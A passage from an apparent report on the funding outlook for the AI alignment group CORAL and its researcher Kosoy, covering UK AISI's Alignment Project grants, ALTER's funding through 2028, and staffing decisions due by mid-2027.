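A second award from the Alignment Project looks doubtful. When UK AISI announced the first grantees, it said applications for the next round would open in the summer, and its *Our priority research areas* gave summer 2026 as the expected date. AISI has since said in *The Alignment Project* that it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expects to offer further academic grants. If those are open only to universities, CORAL might not qualify, and Kosoy might have to apply through the Technion.

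ALTER expects its own funding, mainly from Open Philanthropy and SFF, to last until the end of 2028, a year longer than that of CORAL, which it used to house. Some of ALTER's grants were not yet final, however. The funding covers ALTER's base budget and its work on AI policy. If CORAL's grants ended, ALTER could formally remain Kosoy's employer, but it would need a new donor to pay her.

CORAL will need a decision on further funding well before its money runs out. Pathak and any other recent recruits will want to know by mid-2027 whether they still have jobs, and Kosoy has found it hard to replace people who can do this work. A new application would therefore have to rely largely on what the group publishes in the next few months.
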